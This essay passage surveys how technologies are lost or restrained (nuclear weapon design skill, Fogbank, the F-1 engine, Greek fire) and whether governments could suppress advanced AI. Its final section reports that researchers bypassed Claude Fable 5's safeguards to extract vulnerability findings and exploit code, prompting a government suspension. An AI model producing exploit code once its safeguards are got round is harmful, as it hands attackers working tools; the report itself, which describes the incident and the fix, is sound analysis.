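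Designers compensated with what they called *judgement*. This was a feel for what would work, which parts of a program to trust, and whether a small irregularity, such as the age of a component, would matter. One designer tried to put it all into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

New designers learned from senior ones, as apprentices do. The interviewees thought that a newcomer with the right background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. In the late 1980s the country had about fifty good designers by one estimate and seventy by another, far fewer than Henrich's equation implies are needed to maintain either skill in the earlier example. The designers kept their skill anyway, probably because senior designers taught newcomers closely and because failed test explosions made bad judgement obvious.

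The factories relied on unwritten knowledge too. One specialist wrote that the documents had never been exact enough to guarantee that a factory could make the same thing twice, since specifying everything would be "an infinite task". Workers learned to fill the gaps, and when they nicked or scratched a part, they often asked the designers whether it was still usable. In the late 1980s the designers answered 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon. The same specialist warned that suppliers go out of business, new safety rules forbid old materials, and "improved" parts fail in unexpected ways.

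MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that their interviewees had reasons to exaggerate. The laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and designers were also defending their own jobs when they said that only experience could keep the weapons reliable. Most of the designers had worked on compact modern warheads with little margin for error, which require more judgement than simpler weapons.

### Whether the bomb could be uninvented

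MacKenzie and Spinardi think that, contrary to the common view, nuclear weapons could be uninvented in "an important (though qualified) sense". Textbook physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but designing weapons also takes judgement that is not written down. If all design work stopped for about two generations, the last people with that judgement would die without successors. Later builders would have the documents but would still have to repeat much of the original learning.

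Their historical evidence begins with the wartime project at Los Alamos, whose founders badly underestimated the work. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became its director, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The laboratory had also taken on the purification of plutonium, but much of the growth came from engineering tasks the physicists had expected to be simple.

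*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article by the two researchers, recounts how Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed account of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the project top priority, but copying the design still took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to produce the original. Britain's attempt to copy the American bomb also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on it.

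These durations exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, and the Soviet Union had to do so in an economy wrecked by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this was a massive effort, but argue that Soviet designers also had to build up practical skills. They are probably right, though nobody can say how much of the four years each task took.

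An American experiment in the 1960s tested weapon design without production. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, gave them access only to unclassified information and asked for a credible design, which they produced. Their success is good evidence that a basic design does not require an apprenticeship with experienced designers. However, they did not have to build anything, and many of the skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe are used in making weapons rather than designing them.

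MacKenzie and Spinardi give three further reasons not to overstate their case. Later builders would know that a bomb is possible, which would encourage them and help them concentrate on methods that could work. Some of the relevant skills would survive in civil nuclear power and the conventional arms industry. A government content with a crude weapon might avoid much of the difficulty. South Africa's programme, which took some short cuts, was much smaller than those of the great powers.

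MacKenzie and Spinardi claim only that the need for tacit knowledge acts like friction, which slows movement without preventing it. A state that secretly tried to rearm after a long period of disarmament would need more time, and foreign intelligence agencies would have a better chance of noticing. They still consider control of bomb fuel essential, as it has been in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) develops the idea further, arguing that states can make disarmament harder to reverse by taking apart the whole system that sustains the weapons, including its materials, institutions and skills.

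### Whether better computers can replace experience

Later builders would also have far better computers than designers had in the 1940s or the 1980s. If a program can predict what a weapon will do, its users may not need decades of experience. The American laboratories learned about relying on such predictions during an early pause in testing.

The United States voluntarily stopped nuclear tests for three years from 1958. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that staff came to rely on and trust their computer programs more during this time, especially after some senior people left. One recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected their warheads, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in service. The senior staff who left might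 have made the same mistake, so the episode is better evidence that misplaced confidence grew in less than three years than that a skill was lost.

The present pause in nuclear testing has lasted since 1992. To compensate, the government bought the laboratories some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and paid for experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* says this equipment has improved scientists' understanding of the physics and helped the laboratories recruit and train a new generation. But senior managers repeatedly told its author that confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on expert judgement.

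Fewer experts now have full experience of developing a warhead. Linton Brooks ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American warheads. He said in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from first idea to military service would fit in one bus, and that most of them could retire the next day. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who has studied weapons designers, found that even deciding to use a new glue in an old weapon could frighten them.

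The laboratories now treat preserving knowledge as a job in itself. A magazine from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes a new approach to teaching people about weapons and a research centre that preserves past work. Outsiders cannot tell how well such measures work. The most convincing check would be a nuclear test, but the measures are meant to make testing unnecessary.

### Fogbank

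One loss in the weapons programme is certain, or nearly so, because the government tried to resume production of a material code-named Fogbank and failed. Fogbank is used in some American warheads, and its composition and purpose are secret. The fullest public account of the failure is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the GAO, which investigates government spending for Congress.

In 2000 NNSA was beginning to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed new Fogbank. The government had last made the material in the 1980s. It had closed the production facilities in the 1990s and then dismantled all but a small pilot plant. Few records of the process existed, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

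NNSA recognised the danger and sensibly planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute in case both efforts failed. According to GAO, the agency carried out each part of this plan badly. The new plant, at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, opened about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. In 2003 the agency moved the pilot plant's money to other weapons, and work there stopped until the following year.

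The agency also dropped the substitute at the outset because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. It had warned against that assumption in its own review of an earlier refurbishment. The Navy preferred Fogbank too, because weapons containing it had worked in nuclear tests and the computer models of the time could not show that the substitute would behave the same way.

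In March 2007 NNSA found that its final trial batches were faulty. It declared the problem an emergency and put both laboratories and factories to work on it, but the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was still a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing production and $23 million on reviving the substitute. The remaining $24 million kept an assembly plant in Texas and its technicians on standby.

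Engineers eventually traced the fault to modern cleaning methods. Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, reports that they learned from the few surviving notes that the original team had struggled with similar problems. They then realised that the old Fogbank had contained an impurity that it needed. The modern methods, which did not exist when the material was first made, were removing the source of that impurity from the ingredients. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites a 2009 Los Alamos article that also identifies an impurity as the key.

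The original workers probably did not know that the process depended on the impurity, since they would have had every reason to record it. If so, the missing knowledge was not even tacit, because nobody had ever had it, and veterans given the purer ingredients might have failed too. Continuous production would still have helped, because workers who got a bad batch soon after changing their cleaning method would have had an obvious reason to suspect the change.

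In an August 2009 statement, reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA said that it had never lost the recipe and had needed to start again only because of a decision in the early 1990s to end production and dismantle the plant. That describes a production-base loss, but the auditors wrote that the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make the material. Both accounts can be true if the recipe survived without the detail that mattered, and the faulty batches suggest that this happened.

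Advocates of a new generation of warheads cited Fogbank as evidence that the old ones had become too hard to maintain. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns against such weapons, replied that the government had only needed to give production some priority. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the audit as blaming poor planning and management at least as much as anything else. The new plant opened about a year late and the warhead was also a year late, which supports this reading. But even the original schedule allowed two years for relearning the process, which would have been unnecessary if the staff had still known how to make Fogbank.

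The same audit describes a loss that NNSA never had to repair. The B61 bomb needed a material that the agency no longer made, and its attempt to manufacture an alternative failed after an $11 million cost overrun. The military then dropped an outdated requirement, so the agency could reuse the old material, and it salvaged enough from bombs it was dismantling. People in post-Roman Britain got their cut stone in much the same way. Salvage works only while old supplies last, and the agency needed less material because the government had cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds.

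### Why the F-1's drawings were not enough

The government never resumed production of the F-1 engine. Each Saturn V used five F-1s at lift-off, and the rocket last flew in 1973. Engineers who returned to the design four decades later had the drawings, but they took surviving engines apart to find out how they had been made, partly because the builders had made adjustments without recording them.

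The supplies needed to build the engine from its drawings were also gone. According to *Technically Lost*, many components and assembly tools were specially made for the F-1, some were unique, and standard modern parts often would not work in their place. If a drawing specified a valve from a firm that closed in 1975, even an engineer who understood it perfectly would have to design a new valve and change the parts around it to fit. A complete archive would also have needed the suppliers' drawings and the designs of their tools.

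The loss was limited to this engine. The United States could still build large rocket engines, but it could not build this one again without a great deal of new work. Even with perfect records, modern engineers would have redesigned much of it, because a machine can now make in one piece parts that once took laborious handwork. Nobody has put the engine back into production, so the full cost of doing so is unknown.

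Ordinary companies have lost products in similar ways. Polaroid stopped making instant film in 2008, and the exact chemistry effectively disappeared with the production line. A group of enthusiasts, the Impossible Project, had to develop a new version. McDonald's changed the recipe of its "special sauce" in 1991 and then lost the original. In 2004 it reconstructed the sauce with one of its suppliers. This suggests that a secret is safer when more than one organisation holds part of it.

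### Soviet laboratories after 1991

American weapons laboratories lost skills while their country was stable and wealthy, but Soviet laboratories had to survive the collapse of the state that funded them. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Western governments worried less that knowledge would disappear than that unemployed weapons scientists would sell it abroad. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* examines where would-be nuclear states found their experts if they did not recruit these scientists.

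MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews suggest that a Soviet designer who emigrated alone would have been less useful than many people feared. American designers said that judgement belonged partly to the group. Colleagues reviewed every proposal, sometimes so harshly that its author wept, and one designer guessed that only one idea in twenty reached a full test. A lone emigrant would have left behind the colleagues who caught his mistakes and the machinists who turned his drawings into working parts. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could lose much of its ability well before its last expert left. However, Soviet laboratories may have worked differently from American ones, and secrecy makes it hard to measure what they lost.

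From 1994 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research through a centre in Moscow. The main purpose was to keep them from working for hostile governments, but the grants must also have kept some teams together.

Russia officially had nearly a million researchers across all fields in 1990 and about 426,000 in 2000, which gives a rough measure of the disruption. Some of those who left emigrated, but many more took other jobs in Russia. These figures exaggerate the loss of ability, because the people who left were not all equally skilled and some institutes had been overstaffed. They may also hide serious damage, since a field can keep most of its staff but have hardly any young people to train.

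Some of the most demanding Soviet engineering outlasted the Soviet Union because foreigners paid for it. From 2000, American Atlas rockets flew with Russian engines descended from one that Soviet engineers had developed for the heavy rocket Energia. Nobody in the United States ordered another F-1 engine, even though the country remained the richest in the world.

### How long loss and recovery took

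The table compares how long each skill or workforce took to decline with the effort needed to restore it. Only Fogbank has a published cost.

| Case | Time to loss | Time to recover | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | About a decade, or less, after production ended | Eight years from the first plans to the first refurbished warhead; about two and a half from the opening of the new plant | $69 million in extra costs, without the new plant itself |
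| Sound judgement of warhead programs, 1958–61 | Less than three years | Tests exposed the error once they resumed | Unknown |
| F-1 engine | At some point between the end of production and 2013 | Nobody has resumed production | Unknown |
| Polaroid instant film | Almost at once in 2008 | About two years for a first replacement | Unknown |
| Russian research workforce | More than half of researchers gone in ten years | Numbers have not recovered | Unknown |

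The times to loss are mostly upper limits, because an organisation discovers that it has lost a skill only when it next needs it. Fogbank's makers may have lost theirs within a year or two of the plant's closure, when the staff moved on. The cases are also all famous failures. Factories have surely restarted many old processes without trouble, but those restarts were not audited and so are missing from this record.

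Recovering Fogbank cost little by the programme's standards. The extra $69 million was roughly 2 per cent of NNSA's 2009 estimate of about $3.1 billion for refurbishing the W76. The engineers also had advantages that people recovering an older skill might lack. A pilot plant was still standing, a few notes survived, and the engineers could find out what the original material had contained. The Navy could also wait, because replacing ageing parts could keep the old warheads in service.

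Less than a third of the $69 million was spent on solving the production problem. The rest paid for developing the substitute and keeping an idle assembly plant ready. The substitute may have been the better investment. Computer models had improved enough since 2001 to increase confidence in it, and Los Alamos officials told GAO that NNSA planned to approve it by the end of 2009. Once approved, it could replace Fogbank in the W76 if production failed again.

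## What catalogues of abandoned and lost technologies show about how often it happens

Fogbank and the F-1 are well known because remaking them proved so hard, so they can't be used to estimate how often such losses happen. Famous bans have the same limitation as evidence of how often states stop a technology. Calculating a frequency requires both the number of technologies people lost or gave up and the number they could have lost or given up. Several writers have worked on the first number by collecting as many cases as they could find, but hardly anyone has the second.

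### Looking for an extinct tool

Before Kevin Kelly claimed that no species of technology had ever gone globally extinct, he tested the idea on a page of a nineteenth-century Montgomery Ward mail-order catalogue. Boing Boing's *Old tech never goes* (2006) reports that he found every product on the page still on sale, including hand ploughs, corn shellers and lard presses. In 2011 the science journalist Robert Krulwich told Kelly that he could find an extinct tool within half an hour. NPR's *Tools Never Die. Waddaya Mean, Never?* (2011) reports that Krulwich went through six pages of farm tools in Montgomery Ward's 1895 catalogue and found that every one was still being made.

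This test is informative because it covers everything on the page, not just the items that people remember. Suppose the six pages listed 200 tools. If 1.5 per cent of such tools had gone out of production everywhere, a sample of that size would have only about a 5 per cent chance of containing none of them (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The true rate for goods of this kind is therefore probably very low. But these goods were little more than a century old, had sold in large numbers and suited small farms, which are still common in much of the world. The test provides no evidence about secret weapons or about crafts that a few ancient workshops practised.

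Krulwich then asked the public for suggestions and chose three finalists: the *corvus*, a spiked bridge that Roman sailors dropped onto enemy ships; the ferrite memory cores of early computers; and radium suppositories. Kelly answered in *Technologies Don't Go Extinct* that people still make gangplanks, ferrite cores for other purposes, and radioactive devices for treating the rectum. Krulwich conceded, though Kelly allows that the dispute may be "a game of semantics". Kelly counts the gangplank as a surviving form of the *corvus* even though it is hardly a weapon, and if the categories of technology are broad enough, none will ever die out.

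Places Journal's *Extinct*, an essay on obsolete objects, also finds that very little has disappeared completely. Most of its examples, such as the slide rule, gave way to something that did the job better. According to the essay, extinction is clearest when governments or regulators enforce it, as when public health policies removed ashtrays from public places. Even then, some of the objects usually survive. Britain outlawed the Invacar, a three-wheeled car for disabled drivers, in 2003, but an American collector has been buying the remaining ones.

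### How many losses were permanent

According to *Technically Lost*, Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who compiled a historical "tech tree" of inventions, has argued that very few technologies flourished and then vanished without anyone recovering or equalling them. He sorts the usual candidates by cause, which rules out many of them. Some, such as the mirrors Archimedes supposedly used to burn Roman ships, probably never worked. Others, such as Inca stonecutting, were feats of skill that people later mistook for secret techniques. Some real inventions never spread beyond one person. Girolamo Segato, a nineteenth-century Italian, found a way to turn parts of corpses to stone while keeping their colour and shape, but he destroyed his notes and died soon afterwards.

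People can lose technologies they need. The Royal Navy cared a great deal about scurvy and still lost the cure. Important devices are probably harder to lose, because engineers document them and a rival can often take a surviving example apart. But the claim that people lose only what they do not need becomes circular if the loss itself counts as proof that nobody cared.

Maas grades his cases on a ten-step scale, from technologies that never existed, through those that are merely out of date, to losses so complete that nobody remembers them. His lists contain sixteen entries for technologies that people lost and later recovered or reinvented, and six for methods that remain unknown but have since been equalled. One entry, the Electronium, an early electronic machine that composed music, is a loss that nobody has matched.

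These counts are less reliable than they look. Maas uses Segato's method as his scale's example of a genuine loss but omits it from his final list. Roman concrete appears among both the recovered technologies and the unknown methods. Another entry counts the bow as lost by Aboriginal Australians, on the grounds that people in Africa had invented it up to 70,000 years ago and Australia had none when Europeans arrived, but the first Australians may never have had it.

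The evidence that many losses were temporary is stronger, because it does not depend on any one entry. Maas quotes the historian Beatrice Heuser, who finds that until the late eighteenth century people repeatedly forgot military inventions and reinvented them much later. Her examples extend well past that period. Inventors independently came up with the submarine in 1776, 1797 and 1879, and with a hand grenade that explodes on impact in 1861 and 1905. Some gaps were far longer. According to Maas, nobody matched the scale of sanitation in the Indus Valley cities until the Romans did 2,500 years later.

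### Greek fire and its substitutes

Whether a loss is permanent often depends on what counts as a substitute. The Byzantines began using Greek fire in the 670s. It burned on water, and their crews sprayed it at enemy ships through tubes. The Arabs and Bulgars captured some of the equipment but never managed to copy the weapon. The Byzantines had divided the work of making and operating it so that few people, if any, understood the whole system. It disappears from accounts of battles in the early thirteenth century. Its ingredients are still uncertain, though modern suggestions include naphtha, pine resin and quicklime.

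The whole world has lost Greek fire if the technology was a particular recipe, but if it was a way of setting ships alight with a burning liquid, twentieth-century armies recovered it with napalm and flamethrowers. Maas takes the second view and calls Greek fire an "obsolete enigma". By the standard that counts a gangplank as a surviving form of the corvus, Greek fire may never have died out, since somebody was always making some kind of incendiary weapon.

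The number of technologies counted as lost also depends on when the catalogue is compiled. A historian in 1850 could have listed Greek fire as lost and unequalled. The later invention of napalm moved it to another category, although the Byzantines still had to defend Constantinople without Greek fire in 1453. The Electronium is a similar case, because software can now compose music. A historian who accepts napalm as a substitute for Greek fire could reasonably accept software as a substitute for the Electronium, and so list no genuine losses.

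### Three collections of restraint

Cases of restraint are harder to collect, because the compiler has to show that somebody wanted a technology, could have had it, and held back. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where concern about harm to others outweighed a large gain. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives three cases that the group has investigated and eleven that it considers plausible. Maas began with the cases in *Paths Untaken*, his essay for Verfassungsblog, and has said in online comments that his longer list has about 160 candidates. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) asked whether protesters had helped to stop technologies that resemble AI.

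| Collection | What qualifies | Method | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Someone could have gained substantially but held back because of harm that would fall on others | Brainstorming, asking people and reading, then studying promising cases | 3 cases investigated |
| Maas | Delay, restraint or abandonment, for almost any reason | A broad survey, with subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was | About 160 candidates, many needing further work |
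| Harrison | Developers and dangers resemble those of AI, and protest may have mattered | Two to four hours of research on each case | 6 cases |

AI Impacts has the strictest rule for including cases. Its three cases are nuclear power in some countries; *challenge trials*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine; and *geoengineering*, here meaning putting particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a thousandth of that amount in costs. It concludes that social norms can outweigh even very large incentives, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators also have reason to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving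 something useful.

The author's main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. The benefits of a cooler planet would be spread across the world, and a drug company that finished its vaccine trials a month or two early might have earned little extra. If nobody could have collected most of the value, then holding back meant giving up little, and the cases may not meet the project's own definition.

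Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict. His rule for including cases is much looser, though. He includes the flying shuttle, a simple weaving device introduced in 1733, after people had been weaving for some five thousand years, but the delay wasn't restraint because nobody had thought of the device before. He also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, where both villagers and samurai kept their guns.

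Harrison estimates how much protest raised the chance of each outcome. If a ban had a 60 per cent chance with protests and 40 per cent without, the protests' effect would be 20 percentage points. His highest estimate is 40 to 70 points, for changes to British climate policy in 2019, and his lowest is 1 to 10, for the strengthening of an international treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals. He acknowledges that these are guesses and discloses that he has taken part in protests about AI.

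An early version of his calculation assumed that the outcome was certain once people had protested, which would have turned the 20 points in the example into 60. He revised the definition after a reader pointed out the mistake. A more basic limitation is that he chose cases where protest might have worked, so they cannot show how often protests succeed. He also defines stopping a technology generously, and includes fossil fuels, which by his own figure supply 84 per cent of the world's energy.

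### Why the counts mislead

Lists of lost technologies leave out whatever disappeared without a trace. Maas, in *No True Scotland*, gives the example of wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall that the Kushan rulers built near modern Peshawar in the second century. They were taller than almost anything in Rome, but they burned down. A compiler who relies on surviving ruins will overrepresent stone construction. Unbuilt technologies are just as easy to miss, since a project that a committee rejected may be recorded only in a footnote.

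Fame distorts the lists in the other direction, because people remember dramatic losses and later writers copy the stories without checking them. Writers who doubt that restraint works also repeat unchecked stories. Harrison quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, whose book *The Coming Wave* cites the Ottoman Empire's lack of a printing press before 1727 as a failed attempt to contain a technology. The supposed ban on printing may never have existed.

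Some supposed restraint was only a sensible response to cost. AI Impacts lists the use of nuclear explosions in construction as a plausible case of resisted temptation. Harrison excluded the American programme to develop them because he thinks rising costs, poor commercial prospects and a weaker political rationale were the main reasons it ended. He also excluded the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner that the US Senate stopped funding in 1971. Environmental groups had lobbied against it, but its technical problems and growing expense may have mattered more.

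Maas's claim that electric cars declined because petrol cars seemed more masculine is open to the same objection. Poor batteries are a simpler explanation, since early electric cars could not travel far before recharging. The two explanations overlap somewhat, since people saw electric cars as feminine partly because the cars suited short trips and did not need cranking by hand. But if better batteries would have kept electric cars in use, their decline is poor evidence that culture can stop a useful technology.

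Restraint can also keep a technology expensive, so someone who looked only at its current price might conclude that it had simply failed in the market. AI Impacts notes that nuclear plants were getting cheaper as the industry gained experience, until regulation and public opposition reduced construction from around 1970. Builders then had fewer chances to learn, and the plants stayed expensive.

A stop that is still in force presents a different problem, because nobody knows how long it will last. If a ban has a 2 per cent chance of ending in any year, it will last 50 years on average and has about a 55 per cent chance of surviving its first 30 (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). After 30 years it would look the same as a permanent ban. A list compiled in 2005 might have recorded climate scientists' refusal to study geoengineering as lasting. They had avoided the research for decades, but the editor of a leading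 journal broke the taboo in 2006, and the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years.

### Whether ancient cases count

Many of the most striking cases come from societies very different from modern ones. In *No True Scotland*, Maas argues for judging each premodern case on its merits rather than excluding them all, though he accepts that recent societies usually have more to teach. He considers five ways of deciding which societies were technological enough to count, including whether they built great monuments, looked after their people or contributed to the industrial revolution, and finds that none gives a clear boundary. For example, historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so they cannot say which earlier inventions led to it.

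He is right that excluding awkward cases in advance could make a theory impossible to refute. His rule works well for finding out what is possible, since one well-documented society can show that people once managed without a technology others thought essential. It works less well for estimating how often something happens today, because a small, isolated population without writing could lose a craft much more easily than a modern industry with customers and archives on several continents. An average across both would describe neither, so the premodern cases belong in the record but should be counted separately.

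### Which claims about frequency survive

Kelly's claim that technologies "never" disappear is too strong if a recipe counts as a technology, because Greek fire and Segato's method are lost. The catalogue test does support the narrower claim that ordinary manufactured goods of the past century or so very rarely disappear from the whole world. Local and temporary losses have been much more common and have sometimes lasted for centuries, but nobody can give a rate for them. The modern losses often involved technologies that were secret or that depended on specialised suppliers and unwritten skill.

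The claim that nobody can ever stop a valuable technology also fails, because one sound counterexample refutes it. To show that restraint is common, we would need to know how many comparable technologies inventors and governments seriously considered, and we don't have that total for Maas's 160 candidates. They would be 16 per cent of 1,000 technologies, but 0.16 per cent of 100,000.

Nuclear weapons are the exception, because scholars have tried to list every government that explored them, and about two-thirds of those governments stopped before acquiring one. But that rate covers governments' decisions about a single technology, and most of the others on these lists were cheaper or easier to hide. To get a broader rate of restraint, someone would have to trace every item on an old list, as Kelly did with his catalogue page. They could, for example, take every weapon that a defence ministry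 proposed in 1960 and find out what became of each one.

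## Whether governments could suppress advanced AI

Governments have controlled nuclear weapons better than China has controlled Bitcoin mining, partly because bomb fuel comes from large plants, while people can mine Bitcoin in a shed. AI partly resembles both. Training a *frontier model*, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of scarce chips, but the finished weights are a file that anyone can copy. A government could try to stop people from training new frontier models, running existing ones, or possessing the weights.

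The table shows what each ban would require. A *closed model* is one whose developer keeps the weights secret and lets customers use it over the internet.

| Target | What a state would have to control | Visibility | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Chip factories, chip sales and large data centres | High, as long as training needs thousands of chips | Plants that make bomb fuel |
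| Running closed models | A handful of companies | High | Internet cables and operators |
| Running open-weight models | Anyone who owns or rents suitable chips | High for large services, low for private use | Bitcoin mining |
| Possessing weights | Every storage device | Very low | Unregistered guns in Tokugawa villages |

### Training new models

Few companies can supply the chips needed to train advanced AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The 2023 AI Impacts essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that this concentration makes regulation easier, because only a few companies would have to cooperate.

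Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that companion bills proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would restrict AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is working. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading 2023 chip achieves during training, a developer would need about 2,900 chips running for 100 days to reach the limit. That many chips would fit in an ordinary data centre, so inspectors would do better to trace chips from the factory than to look for suspicious buildings. The largest training runs use far more chips and are harder to hide.

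A fixed limit would also become less useful as training methods improved. If, hypothetically, the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that once took 2,900 chips would take about 90 after five years and three after ten. AI Impacts expects such progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, because money and talent would move to other industries, but this assumes that no major country keeps its AI industry going.

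Large data centres also face local opposition. Landes reports that American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in the November 2026 elections, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A developer they turn away can build elsewhere, much as China's Bitcoin miners moved abroad.

### The chip embargo against China

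Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. It still licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200 chips, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

The embargo has not stopped Chinese companies from building advanced models. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He supports stricter controls, which gives him a reason to describe the race as close. If his estimate is right, the lead is much shorter than the few years he hoped an embargo would bring, and far shorter than the roughly twenty years by which American cotton spinners trailed Arkwright. The embargo may still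 have held China back, but nobody can observe how its developers would have done with unlimited chips.

The embargo is also being evaded. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, calls for stricter export controls and more policing of chip smuggling. He also thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. China would not need to train a model whose weights it had stolen, so an embargo on chips cannot make up for poor security at the laboratories.

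### Running models and keeping copies

A government can suppress a closed model by giving an order to its developer. Such an order would not remove an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because each download is a complete copy that works without the developer. Anyone with a copy can duplicate it, rename it or keep it offline. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

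Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider of an open-weight model could stop offering it for download, but could not delete the copies people already have.

A ban on running such a model could still reduce its use. Serving thousands of customers takes many chips, and the authorities can easily find a company that advertises and sends invoices. Private users would be much harder to find. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the idea of an AI slowdown with American efforts in the 1990s to limit cryptography, the techniques that keep messages secret. That precedent is discouraging for anyone who wants to control weights, because encryption software spread abroad despite export restrictions, and the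 government dropped most of those restrictions in 2000.

The value of banning closed models depends on how good the open ones are. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. If Amodei's estimate applies to those models, people who lost access to the best American model could often use one no more than a year behind. The gap may be wider for some skills, such as breaking into computers. A worldwide ban on training would stop open models from improving, but people would keep the ones they already have.

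### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government tested its power over a closed model in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version.

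Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a finding by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile users could bypass the safeguards too.

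This was formally an embargo, but its effect was suppression. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time government intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

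The suspension lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and report malicious activity, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. He reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

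The order removed the model from use as quickly as an internet shutdown cuts off a country, and for a similar reason, since officials had to deal with only one company. It probably did much less to keep hostile users from getting the dangerous ability. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the code for exploiting one of them. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which is known for open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were sound, anyone who wanted this help could have got it elsewhere throughout the suspension.

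### Who would order a lasting ban

The Fable 5 order relied on existing export-control powers. A permanent ban on superintelligence would need a new law, and President Trump opposes even a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In June he signed an executive order asking companies to let the government examine new models before release, but compliance is voluntary.

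Voters seem much keener on rules. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. In the November elections the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat backed a ban, overriding a veto of it would take about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The United States fits Mann's description of a modern democracy fairly well. It could probably enforce a ban on large training runs at home but has trouble deciding to impose one.

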